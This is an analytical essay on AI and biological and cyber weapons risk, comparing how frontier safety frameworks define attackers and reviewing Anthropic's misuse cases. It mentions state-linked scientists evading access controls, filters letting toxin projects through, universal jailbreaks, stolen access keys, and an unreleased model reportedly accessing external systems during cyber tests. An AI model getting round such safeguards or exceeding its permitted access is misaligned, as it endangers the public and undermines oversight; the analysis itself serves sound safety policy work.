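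Anthropic argues that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated attacker, because a capable one would make the work look beneficial. Investigators should bear that in mind, but it means that innocent scientists can't show their innocence by doing work that looks beneficial. Suppose one project in 200 secretly serves a weapon, and all 200 look like medical research. The chance that any given project serves a weapon is still 1 in 200 after investigators see that it looks medical. They would need to find something more common in weapons projects than in honest ones, such as work on spreading an agent over a wide area.

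The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence of dual-use research by state-linked people who evade its controls, not of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse.

Press coverage was less careful. The headline of Combs's article in the Emirati newspaper The National, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, describes research that "could support" weapons as weapons research. The article does quote an unnamed user of the social network X, who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them without asking questions. It also mentions accusations that AI companies stir up panic to show how powerful their models are.

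An anonymous post, though not much of a critique, is right that readers have to take Anthropic's word for its biology findings. Anthropic published technical traces that other companies could use to check its account of the Russian hacking group. It published nothing comparable for biology, for the good reason that identifying the scientists or their laboratories might endanger them. Anthropic did share its findings in the chikungunya case with other AI companies and government authorities, who are better able to check them.

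The suspicion about Anthropic's motives is harder to apply here, because a company that wanted to advertise its model's power would be unlikely to describe the model's help as clerical or admit that its filters let two toxin projects through. But the cases support restrictions that Anthropic already favours, and Anthropic chose which cases to publish.

### What governments say about current programmes

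The American government has made much stronger claims about state biological weapons, but they have little to do with AI. In its April 2025 report on compliance with arms control treaties during 2024, the State Department (2025) assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them. It judged that Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and was extensively modernising old facilities. It also judged that North Korea has a dedicated national programme and can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins that could serve as weapons.

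The department was less definite about Iran and China. It assessed that Iran hadn't abandoned its intention to research biological agents and toxins for offensive purposes, and could turn legitimate research towards weapons if its leaders asked. It didn't know whether they had ordered anyone to keep that option open. It assessed that China ran an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated it. It also judged that toxin and biotechnology research done by Chinese military medical institutions in 2024 had potential weapons applications. China states that it complies with the treaty and never had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

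These assessments mention AI only once, in the entry on China, where the State Department wrote that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. Any country with competent biologists and internet access probably has the same capability. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military "is using" AI as part of its research, although the State Department had described only a probable capability.

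In its March annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that adversary states "probably maintain" offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes, partly because they believe the United States and its allies have such weapons. It expects some of them to keep investing in production and in delivery systems. China, North Korea and Russia probably know how to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. All three have pursued contagious agents in the past, and North Korea still does.

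The assessment discusses AI at length elsewhere and says it could help design weapons in general, but that passage doesn't mention biology, and AI doesn't come up in the passage on weapons of mass destruction. The closest it comes to linking AI and biological weapons is a warning that advances in fields such as bioinformatics (the use of computers to analyse biological data) and synthetic biology could lead to new biological threats. The agencies may know more than they publish, but what they have published doesn't show that any state is using AI to develop a biological weapon.

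Even when firm, these judgements need some caution. The U.S. Intelligence Community often treats chemical and biological weapons together, and its examples of actual use are chemical, such as Russian assassination attempts with nerve agents. The published assessments also include little of the underlying evidence. In 2002, American agencies were wrongly confident that Iraq had biological weapons.

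The U.S. Intelligence Community judged that most states with chemical or biological programmes developed these weapons for tactical use, such as targeted killings and special military operations. A toxin suits those uses better than a contagious virus, which might spread back to the attacker's own country. The toxin projects in Anthropic's cases, which its filters mostly let through, were therefore closer to what these states reportedly want than the bird flu project was. This doesn't mean the filters failed, since they were meant to prevent catastrophes rather than targeted killings. But a state that wanted help with a small, deniable weapon would meet less resistance from them than one that wanted to start a pandemic.

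Help with design may also matter less to a state than it seems. An article summarised by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, argues that fears of a near-term biological arms race are overstated, and describes a few "persistent problem actors" rather than a general rush to build weapons. It accepts that AI can lower some barriers, but argues that the biggest practical obstacles are still real-world testing and delivery. If so, a model that writes grant applications and designs molecules speeds up the part of the work that was holding states back least.

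### Use, interest and misuse

State-linked use is the best supported of the three possibilities. If Anthropic's account is accurate, at least four of the five projects were linked to a state or military institution, and the sweep found many more, mostly harmless. These scientists were already using commercial AI for real research, whereas the novice who builds a pandemic virus with a chatbot is still hypothetical.

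There is only a little evidence that states want to use Claude for weapons. The scientists wanted the model enough to get it through unauthorised services, but governments fund a great deal of science without choosing the software, and a virologist at a state laboratory may just want to finish a grant application. The best reason to suspect state interest in weapons is the military institute in the chikungunya case, though Klein didn't know what that research was for.

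The evidence doesn't establish state misuse. The State Department defines a biological warfare programme as a leadership-approved effort to acquire or develop agents for use or potential use as weapons. None of the five cases includes a known order from a country's leaders or a known plan to use the results as a weapon. The official findings on Russia and North Korea don't show state misuse of these models either, because they concern programmes much older than the models, and neither mentions AI.

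Misuse may still be hidden among these projects, since a weapons programme could look much the same to a company that sees only the activity on its servers. The cases show that some trained scientists with state backing do have a use for commercial chatbots. A developer that wants to leave such scientists out of its safety case has to show that its model adds little to what they can already do, and Anthropic says it can no longer be certain of that for its newest models.

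## Why governments hack routinely but rarely use disease as a weapon

The hackers who stole a drone's vision system and the scientist who had Claude draft a grant application on relatives of smallpox may both have worked for governments, but only the hackers attacked anybody. This difference long predates AI. States hack one another all the time, but of the many that have prepared to spread disease, very few have done it. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues from the American non-profit NTI, cites a count of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had a programme or probably did. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) names only Japan and South Africa as users, says they used fairly crude weapons for sabotage and against insurgents, and adds that Rhodesia may have done the same.

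Whether AI will change this depends on what has been holding governments back.

### Hacking pays in peacetime

Most government hacking is spying, which is useful every day. Rovner (2019) argued in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* that rival states mostly do five things in cyberspace. They compete to collect information, use it to improve their position, secretly undermine each other's morale and alliances, sabotage each other's equipment, and place assets in foreign networks in case of a later conflict. States can do all five without being at war, and only the last is preparation for war.

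Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think the pressure to hack is stronger than that. In their book *Cyber Persistence Theory* (reviewed by NDU Press, 2023), they argue that the structure of cyberspace gives states an incentive to "pursue gains through cyber exploitation short of armed-attack equivalence". Digital technology changes too fast for a state to secure itself permanently. In *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* (The National Interest), they write that security depends on seizing and keeping the initiative. An article in War on the Rocks compares the usual result to a fait accompli, in which the hacker takes something and leaves the victim to decide whether it is worth a fight.

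Rovner is less sure how much this hacking achieves. A spy agency may not understand the secrets it has stolen, or its own leaders may ignore them, so outsiders can rarely tell who is winning. Scholars in Texas National Security Review's *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest* debated whether Rovner's label fits. But both theories explain why governments don't wait for a crisis before they hack. An attempt takes few resources, and if it fails, they can usually try again.

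### An epidemic has no everyday use

A disease can't be used to steal emails. It could serve at most two of Rovner's five activities, sabotage and perhaps damaging a rival's morale, and it would do both with little precision. Koblentz lists the main drawbacks of biological weapons as delayed effects, dependence on the weather, lasting contamination and danger to the attacker's own forces.

Koblentz nevertheless argues that, contrary to common belief, biological weapons can be useful to an army, because good planning could offset most of their drawbacks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all developed such weapons and plans for using them. But nearly all the uses Koblentz describes arise in a large war, and they favour the side that starts it. The weapons therefore appeal mainly to what Koblentz calls dissatisfied states, which are willing to use violence to change their position,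 and are of little use to a government that wants only a small, short-term advantage.

Biological weapons also make a poor deterrent. They work best against a victim who hasn't prepared for them, so their owner has to keep them secret, and a secret weapon can't deter anyone. In the late 1960s North Korea reportedly acted more aggressively because it thought its new chemical and biological weapons would restrain the United States. The Americans didn't know the weapons existed and responded forcefully.

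In the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that a state gains nothing from a weapon capable of causing a pandemic. It couldn't use the weapon without endangering its own leaders and citizens, and its enemies would know that, so they wouldn't believe a threat to use it.

A state might try to protect its own people with a vaccine. Curran and Eyal reply that even a vaccine that protects 97 percent of people could leave the other 3 percent dead, which is 1.5 million deaths in a country of 50 million. They concede that a leadership facing annihilation might accept those deaths. Their argument also applies only to pandemic weapons, so it doesn't explain why states have avoided anthrax and toxins, which don't spread from person to person.

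### What happens after exposure

If governments wanted only deniability, they would choose disease over hacking more often than they do, because an outbreak can look natural. Koblentz worries that a state or terrorist group might expect to attack with disease anonymously and escape retaliation.

Hacking and biological attacks differ much more in the consequences of being caught than in the chance of it. Rovner notes that victims of hacking have been surprisingly tolerant, and that states may quietly accept one another's covert campaigns as a safer substitute for war. Governments that catch foreign hackers tend to respond with sanctions, criminal charges or a public complaint, which an intelligence service can survive every year. A government exposed even once as the source of an epidemic might not survive the response. During the 1990–91 Gulf War, the United States hinted that it might answer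 a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons.

Gregory Lewis, in the same collection, guesses that about half of the attraction of biological weapons is the prospect of using them covertly, and that reliable ways of identifying attackers would reduce state biological weapons activity by 10 to 25 percent. These are one forecaster's guesses, but they suggest that fear of exposure is only part of what restrains governments.

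Legal prohibition seems to matter mostly because it makes exposure worse for the state. No treaty bans spying. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and keeping them, though the convention allows research and has no system for checking compliance. Most of the states Koblentz listed as suspects had joined the convention. The ban evidently didn't stop them, but it gave them a strong reason to hide the work.

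### Practice is quick for hackers and slow for biologists

A hacker often learns within seconds whether a stolen login works, while a biologist may wait days or weeks to see whether an experiment has worked, and then not know why it failed. A thousand attempts in a row take about 17 hours at one minute each, but 38 years at two weeks each. Laboratories run experiments side by side, which narrows the gap, but it is still very large.

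AI agents widen the gap between hacking and biological weapons. In a network, an agent can try something, read the result and try again without a person present, as the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 showed. In biology, an agent can do this with data and designs, but a person usually has to carry out the experiment.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, thinks this practical side is the main barrier. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she found that gathering the right information and expertise doesn't guarantee success, because so much depends on intangible things such as how a programme organises its staff. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says American scientists told her they needed about two decades to feel they understood their agents well enough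 to use them as weapons. Some scientists first told her that making a biological weapon was easy, then changed their minds when she asked them to describe every stage.

Koblentz considers these obstacles less serious and estimates that turning a pathogen into a weapon takes two to three years. He stresses that Iraq went from research to production in five years, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that after two decades and a great deal of money it had large quantities of agent but no effective way to use them.

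The disagreement affects how much of the non-use of biological weapons can be attributed to choice. If the weapons are very hard to make, most states may not have used them because they had none that worked. That could be true of Iraq, but not of the United States or the Soviet Union, which both had working weapons and are not known to have used them in war. For the most capable states, incentives must explain most of the restraint.

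### Criminals, and people who want mass death

An extortionist can unlock a hospital's files once the ransom is paid, but nobody can stop an epidemic on demand. An epidemic would also draw far more police attention than a stolen database, and it might infect the criminal's family. A profit-seeking criminal's most plausible role in biology is to sell materials or services to somebody with another motive, or to demand money with a bluff.

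People who want to kill as many strangers as possible weigh the same factors almost in reverse. Hacking suits them poorly because it seldom kills many people. Disease could kill many, and its lack of control may not be a drawback to them. Koblentz writes that some extremist groups might welcome severe retaliation as part of an apocalyptic plan.

| Factor in releasing a disease | Government | Criminal group | People seeking mass death |
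|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday payoff | Little outside a major war | Almost none | They don't need one |
| Poor control over who is harmed | Strong reason not to | Reason not to | Acceptable, or even the aim |
| Deniability | Usually essential | Essential | Sometimes unwanted |
| Cost of failure or exposure | Isolation, sanctions, perhaps war | Prison | May not matter to them |
| Legal prohibition | Makes exposure worse | Adds little | Adds little |
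| Slow feedback | Affordable with staff and years | Not worth the wait | Serious obstacle |

For the last group, almost the only obstacle is the difficulty of the work. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, also writing for NTI, conclude that the world should stop such groups by denying them materials and expertise, but should stop states by changing what they stand to gain or lose. They quote an estimate that 3,000 named apocalyptic groups once existed. Even if that is right, hardly any are known to have worked on a biological weapon, so violent or apocalyptic beliefs are a poor sign that somebody will try to make one.

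### Research, possession and release

A state can research dangerous biology, build and keep a weapon, or release one. Many governments have good reasons to do the research, which is legal and may produce vaccines, defences and scientific prestige even if nobody ever wants a weapon. A few may see reasons to keep a weapon, which is illegal but may look to their leaders like insurance. Hardly any have a reason to release one, because they would face all the consequences described above.

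The Soviet Union went as far as possible with the first two. It decided to build a large programme around the new tools of biotechnology at about the time President Nixon ended the American one in November 1969, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. A false American story about a secret weapons programme may have encouraged the Soviet leaders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. At Vector, one of the main facilities, leading virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced colleagues training them. Rigid planning and secrecy led some staff to fake results. Yet after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the country produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of smallpox and plague agents,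 according to the reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. When Mikhail Gorbachev ordered a halt in 1990, Koblentz writes, the head of the responsible organisation inserted a loophole and kept the order from the directors of his institutes. There is no confirmed case of Soviet forces using any of these weapons in war.

Aum Shinrikyo spent about six years trying to make biological weapons and failed at every stage, partly because its leaders overruled its scientists. It had plenty of money and some trained scientists, and the police interfered little because they were wary of a religious organisation. The cult spread what it believed were biological weapons on a dozen occasions in the early 1990s. The material was harmless, so the public learned of this only years later, at the leaders' trial. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*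 that repeated failure didn't dissuade the cult. It did better with chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a long study of the cult, said that a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

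The Soviet Union had an enormous stock of biological weapons but isn't known to have used them, while Aum Shinrikyo had no effective ones but attacked repeatedly. An AI company watching both would have seen far more alarming biology from the Soviet Union but far more intent to cause an outbreak from Aum Shinrikyo.

States could do most of the worrying research without being the most likely source of an outbreak. Suppose, for example, that in one year 100 state projects and four non-state groups use AI for dangerous biology.

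| | 100 state projects | 4 non-state groups |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that each deliberately causes an outbreak | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Yearly chance that each causes one by accident | 1 in 10,000 | Ignored here |
| Expected outbreaks a year | 0.011 | 0.02 |

States run 96 percent of the projects here but account for only about a third of the expected outbreaks, and almost all of their share comes from accidents. The result depends heavily on the accident rate. If each state project had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accidental outbreak, states would account for 0.051 expected outbreaks a year and would be the most likely source, even though their governments would be no more willing to attack.

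### Four hard cases

North Korea hacks for money, which isn't on Rovner's list. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in virtual assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Rovner's description of state hacking as an intelligence contest is therefore too narrow, but the broader point that hacking has everyday benefits still holds, since a government under heavy sanctions needs hard currency as well as secrets. The State Department also believes North Korea has an offensive biological weapons programme. If so, the same leaders, with the same disregard for treaties, have both options. They hack constantly, but nobody has shown that they ever released a disease. The small benefit of releasing one, the lack of control and the fear of retaliation are likelier reasons than respect for the law.

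Some governments have broken the taboo on biological weapons by using toxins, which the Biological Weapons Convention covers along with germs, to assassinate people. In 1978 an assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in London, almost certainly with ricin. South Africa's programme played a part in assassinations, and in 1975 a congressional inquiry found that the CIA had kept toxins from a programme for clandestine operations, although the president had ordered their destruction. Unlike an epidemic, a toxin lets a government control who dies, and removing an opponent is useful even in peacetime. These cases suggest that the taboo alone restrains governments less than the unsuitability of epidemics as weapons does.

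A state's reasons for not using biological weapons don't prevent accidents, which can also happen in dangerous research that isn't meant to produce a weapon. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and for years the government blamed contaminated meat. The outbreak ended there because anthrax doesn't spread between people, but a contagious agent might have been harder to contain. The H1N1 flu that reappeared in 1977, after an absence of about twenty years, so closely resembled strains from around 1950 that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

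NotPetya is the most awkward case for the idea that poor control is enough to deter governments, because a state released something it couldn't control. In June 2017 this malicious software, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, and Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company, reported an attack at the time.

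Perhaps its makers misjudged how far it would spread. But they had much less to fear than the makers of a pandemic virus would. Companies could rebuild their systems, and Wilde, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes cyberattacks on civilian society as largely recoverable. The United States responded mainly with sanctions and criminal charges. A government seems to be deterred from using a weapon it can't control well only when losing control would be terrible for the government itself. A cyberattack that threatened many lives or brought a military response would test this better, but there hasn't been one.

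### Which of these factors AI might change

AI could make the biggest difference to people who already want mass death, because difficulty is nearly all that stops them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that language models will remove that difficulty. She argues that new tools bring new problems, and that somebody still needs enough expertise to notice a problem, find its cause and solve it. The laboratory trial of 153 novices supports her view for mid-2025 models, but it is weak evidence about a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose scientists had some training. A model that could diagnose failed experiments would have addressed one of the cult's main problems, though not its leaders' habit of overruling more knowledgeable members.

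AI might help states keep biological weapons programmes secret. Koblentz notes that the biggest intelligence breakthroughs about secret programmes came from insiders who defected, such as Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Soviet institute. After he reached Britain in 1989, British and American intelligence doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet facilities. If AI replaced some of the specialists a programme needs, fewer people could defect. A state could then keep a hidden weapon with less risk of exposure, even if releasing it remained a bad idea.

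Curran and Eyal point out that as vaccines improve, a state that can protect its own people has less reason to fear its own biological weapon. If AI speeds up vaccine development, it will save many lives in ordinary outbreaks, but it could also make a government that kept the vaccine to itself more willing to consider causing an outbreak deliberately. That government would still have to vaccinate its population without anyone asking why, which seems close to impossible in a large country.

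AI could make a biological attack easier or harder for a state to deny. If more people become able to make a biological weapon, investigators will have more suspects, and a guilty state can more easily blame terrorists. But AI may also help investigators trace an outbreak. AI doesn't change the legal prohibition on biological weapons or give governments a routine use for an epidemic.

AI may weaken a restraint on hacking that has so far worked fairly well. Rovner thinks threats of retaliation can deter major attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, partly because those attacks need so much time, money and organisation. These demands have mostly limited such attacks to governments, which have much to lose from retaliation. If AI agents do most of the work, attackers with much less to lose could attempt them too. An attacker who leaves agents running unsupervised for days may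 also cause damage that nobody intended, so a criminal seeking only money could cause harm on the scale of NotPetya.

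## Which attackers current frameworks and safety cases cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Their biological thresholds depend on which attackers the model would help. For hacking, OpenAI's thresholds depend instead on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow, while Anthropic has no threshold.

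*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the three companies' wording in July 2026. Its quotation of Anthropic's threshold for expert teams was already out of date, because it came from the April version of the policy, which Anthropic had rewritten in May. The table below uses the newer text, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and adds the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The entries for OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* use the paper's quotations. OpenAI's wording may have changed since, because the company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

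The table also includes Clymer and colleagues' worked safety case and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Document | Attackers covered in hacking | Attackers covered in biology | Attackers left out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No threshold | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams | Biological thresholds don't mention states | Focus on teams that are realistic attackers |
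| Anthropic's February risk report | No section on hacking | Small groups with limited resources; moderately resourced teams | All hackers | Focus on a few especially salient risks |
| OpenAI's framework | Anyone | Novices using known agents; experts developing new ones | Experts using known agents, if read literally | None in the thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Anyone | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Highly resourced actors, by implication | None in the threshold |
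| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors in general | Malicious actors in general | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Clymer and colleagues' example | Novices, if a developer applied it to hacking | Novices | Everyone else | Experts judge that only one route to harm matters |

### Biological thresholds combine an attacker with a weapon

Anthropic's lower threshold, for people with "basic technical backgrounds", covers weapons that already exist. A model reaches it if it can significantly help such people make or obtain a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and use it. The comparison quotes this threshold correctly.

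The higher threshold is for new weapons, and its wording has changed considerably. In April 2026 it applied to models that could "significantly help" attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic admitted that month that, read literally, many models already gave such teams significant help. Under the current wording, the model has to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse.

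Anthropic therefore raised the minimum amount of help that counts and lowered the minimum amount of harm. For example, a model could save a team of trained virologists a year's work without being able to replace the specialist they lack. That might have met the April wording, but it wouldn't meet the current one.

OpenAI has two biological thresholds as well. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it gives "novice" attackers meaningful help with creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anterola and colleagues take "novice", which OpenAI puts in quotation marks, to mean somebody with some technical expertise, not a complete beginner. A model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering or synthesis without a person. OpenAI won't deploy a model at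 the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development too.

Google DeepMind's single threshold describes attackers by resources instead of training. It covers "low to medium resourced actors", which includes a highly skilled virologist with a small grant, whom OpenAI's lower threshold doesn't cover. Anterola and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from the wording that these actors have about as much expertise as the people in the other two companies' lower thresholds.

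OpenAI's thresholds cover novices seeking known weapons and experts seeking new ones, but they don't directly cover experts seeking known weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, which had a trained virologist and failed in its attempt to use anthrax, is an example. A model that could help a novice succeed would probably have helped the cult too, so the lower threshold, the one for novices, would have covered it indirectly. The gap matters if a model can rescue a trained scientist's failing project but still can't help a novice succeed.

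Anthropic closes part of this gap. It thinks a developer whose model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold should make a strong argument about "individual users and relatively small teams", whatever their training. But a model reaches that threshold only if it can help people with basic training, so the argument may come too late for a model that helps specialists first.

In its February risk report, Anthropic used different evidence to cover two kinds of attacker. For known weapons, it relied on filters, bug bounties (rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards) and vetting of users who want an exemption. For new weapons, it relied on its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, couldn't yet give well-resourced attackers uplift, and the only safeguard it listed was continued monitoring of the model's abilities. It rated the risk from known weapons "very low but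 not negligible" and the risk from new ones low, with substantial uncertainty.

A safety case that relies on the model being unable to help an attacker fails once the model improves enough, however well its filters stop novices. The current policy plans for this by applying protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider set of uses. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the updated threshold for new weapons, so the February judgement applied to an older threshold as well as an older model.

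### Cyber thresholds describe targets and abilities

OpenAI defines its High and Critical thresholds for hacking by what a model can do, without specifying who uses it. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

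Google DeepMind asks whether a model provides enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Its baseline is a world without generative AI. It also doesn't specify whether the attacker is a state or non-state actor.

Setting a threshold without naming an attacker makes some sense for hacking, because the user's skill matters less when a model does all the work. Such a threshold can also apply when there is no attacker. For example, eWeek reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests.

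The drawback is that a tester doesn't learn which attackers the safeguards have to stop. A company might find that a model can automate attacks, add safeguards that stop amateurs, and never test those safeguards against anyone as patient as an intelligence service. Its framework would then appear to cover every attacker, even though the company had evidence only about amateurs.

A threshold based on attacks against well-defended targets can also leave out attackers indirectly, because many criminals choose poorly defended victims. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm if anyone could use it. About $50 billion of that comes from the two least skilled of their five classes of attacker, through phishing, email fraud and common malicious software. They chose these inputs themselves and call the large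 share from unskilled attackers a modelling choice, so the estimate isn't evidence that such attackers add most of the harm. But it shows how much harm a threshold could miss if it covered only well-defended targets. OpenAI's reference to scaling attacks might cover some of these attackers, but its examples suggest a different focus.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic named sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said it wasn't yet clear where to set a threshold for them. It dropped the category in February 2026 without setting one.

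Two months later, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards for its release. Anthropic's policy required no response to Mythos Preview's score because it had no threshold for the model to cross.

Anthropic restricted access anyway. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos to a group of organisations that secure critical software, and its generally available models now block most cybersecurity work. Security professionals can apply for three levels of wider access. Because Anthropic's scaling policy sets no threshold here, the company could relax these safeguards without breaching that policy.

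With vetting, Anthropic also doesn't have to predict whether a criminal or a spy is more dangerous, because it decides whom to trust and treats everyone else as a possible attacker. This works only if the person using an account is the person Anthropic vetted, but several attackers in 2026 used stolen access keys. Anterola and colleagues argue that an auditor would need to measure how often such safeguards fail, including how often attackers take over accounts or get access through somebody else.

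Regulation hasn't produced a common list of attackers either. Under the EU Code, companies assess whether a model lowers barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they can do, in both biology and hacking, but the Code doesn't rank those actors by skill. California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe by its results: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the term "systemic" risk for the risks in both laws. When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

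A company's choice of which attackers to cover in its framework therefore still matters under the law. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalises developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, not for falling short of a common standard. A developer whose framework covers only novices could presumably comply fully without saying anything about experts.

### Misusing a model and stealing it

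Someone who misuses a deployed model has to get past its filters, and the company can see the requests and ban the account. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it privately and remove its safeguards. The company can't monitor or block that use, so its only defence is security that prevents the theft.

Misusing a model and stealing one are separate threats, and a developer can cover a state under one while excluding it from the other. Anthropic's March 2025 threshold for state programmes concerned what they could do with a model, but the security standard it applied that May excluded those that might try to steal one. The two are consistent because the threshold was for more capable future models, while the security standard was for a model Anthropic was about to release.

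The May 2025 revision of Anthropic's policy also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. According to the changelog, this was because the biological danger Anthropic had in mind required large numbers of people to have an unprotected model. Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request) more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

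This argument is reasonable for novices, who are dangerous mainly in large numbers, but much weaker for expert-backed teams, because one capable team needs only one stolen copy.

The current policy puts misuse and theft side by side, as recommendations for the whole industry:

| Ability the model has reached | Users who shouldn't become much more dangerous | Security against theft |
|---|---|---|
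| Helping people make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic thieves |
| Replacing scarce experts on new weapons | Attackers in general, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Roughly RAND's fourth security level out of five |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Everyone, including teams backed by top-tier states | Roughly the same level, adjusted to the strongest plausible attackers |

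RAND designed its fourth security level to withstand most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, but not the operations those states treat as top priorities. Anthropic adds an unusual exception for models that automate research, under which developers wouldn't have to treat one another as possible thieves if a credible safety regime bound them all. This would exclude other developers because of an agreement, rather than because they gain little uplift or are hard to stop.

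Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its firmer plan for new biological weapons is the wider set of protected uses, but Anthropic doesn't promise that this will withstand every well-resourced attacker. That plan contains what Anthropic has promised, while the table lists what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Only the recommendation on automated research names state-backed users. Anterola and colleagues conclude that state biological programmes are beyond the scope of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher thresholds, but the text is less clear. Anthropic's recommendation on new weapons refers to "threat actors" without an upper limit, and a state programme could easily be a well-resourced team. A state would gain the kind of help the threshold describes unless it already employed the necessary specialist.

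States are therefore seldom explicitly excluded from misuse. They tend to be left out because the thresholds give weaker attackers as examples, and because the people who test the safeguards are also weaker than states. Anthropic acknowledged the second problem in February 2026, when it wrote that it might one day need to stop attackers "more sophisticated than what we can simulate" with existing tests such as bug bounties. It set a goal of building a better red-teaming method, which it hoped would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored teams.

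Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal in October, having built an automated system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The goal was to match or beat what the bounty hunters found collectively. Success would show that Anthropic can test its filters harder than hundreds of outsiders can, which is useful, but it wouldn't show how well the filters would work against a state agency.

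### Why the Clymer safety case covers only novices

Clymer and colleagues are more open about whom they leave out. They estimate risk only from novices with less than $30,000, and leaving out everyone else depends on a claim they call C1.

The hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant won't raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. Claim C1 limits the argument to one route to harm. Claim C2 is that the assistant won't raise risk above the threshold through that route, provided the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures. Claim C3 is that the safeguards will stay in place.

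Most of the work goes into C2. Specialists write a set of harmful requests, a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long that takes. Testers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds to their recorded times, based on a separate test of how hard it is to get around a ban.

The developer then combines those times with experts' estimates of how many novices try to cause harm each year, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed. If the safeguards take long enough to defeat, many novices run out of time and the estimated risk falls. Testing continues after release, and the developer allows itself a month to fix a dangerous weakness. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after somebody found a universal jailbreak.

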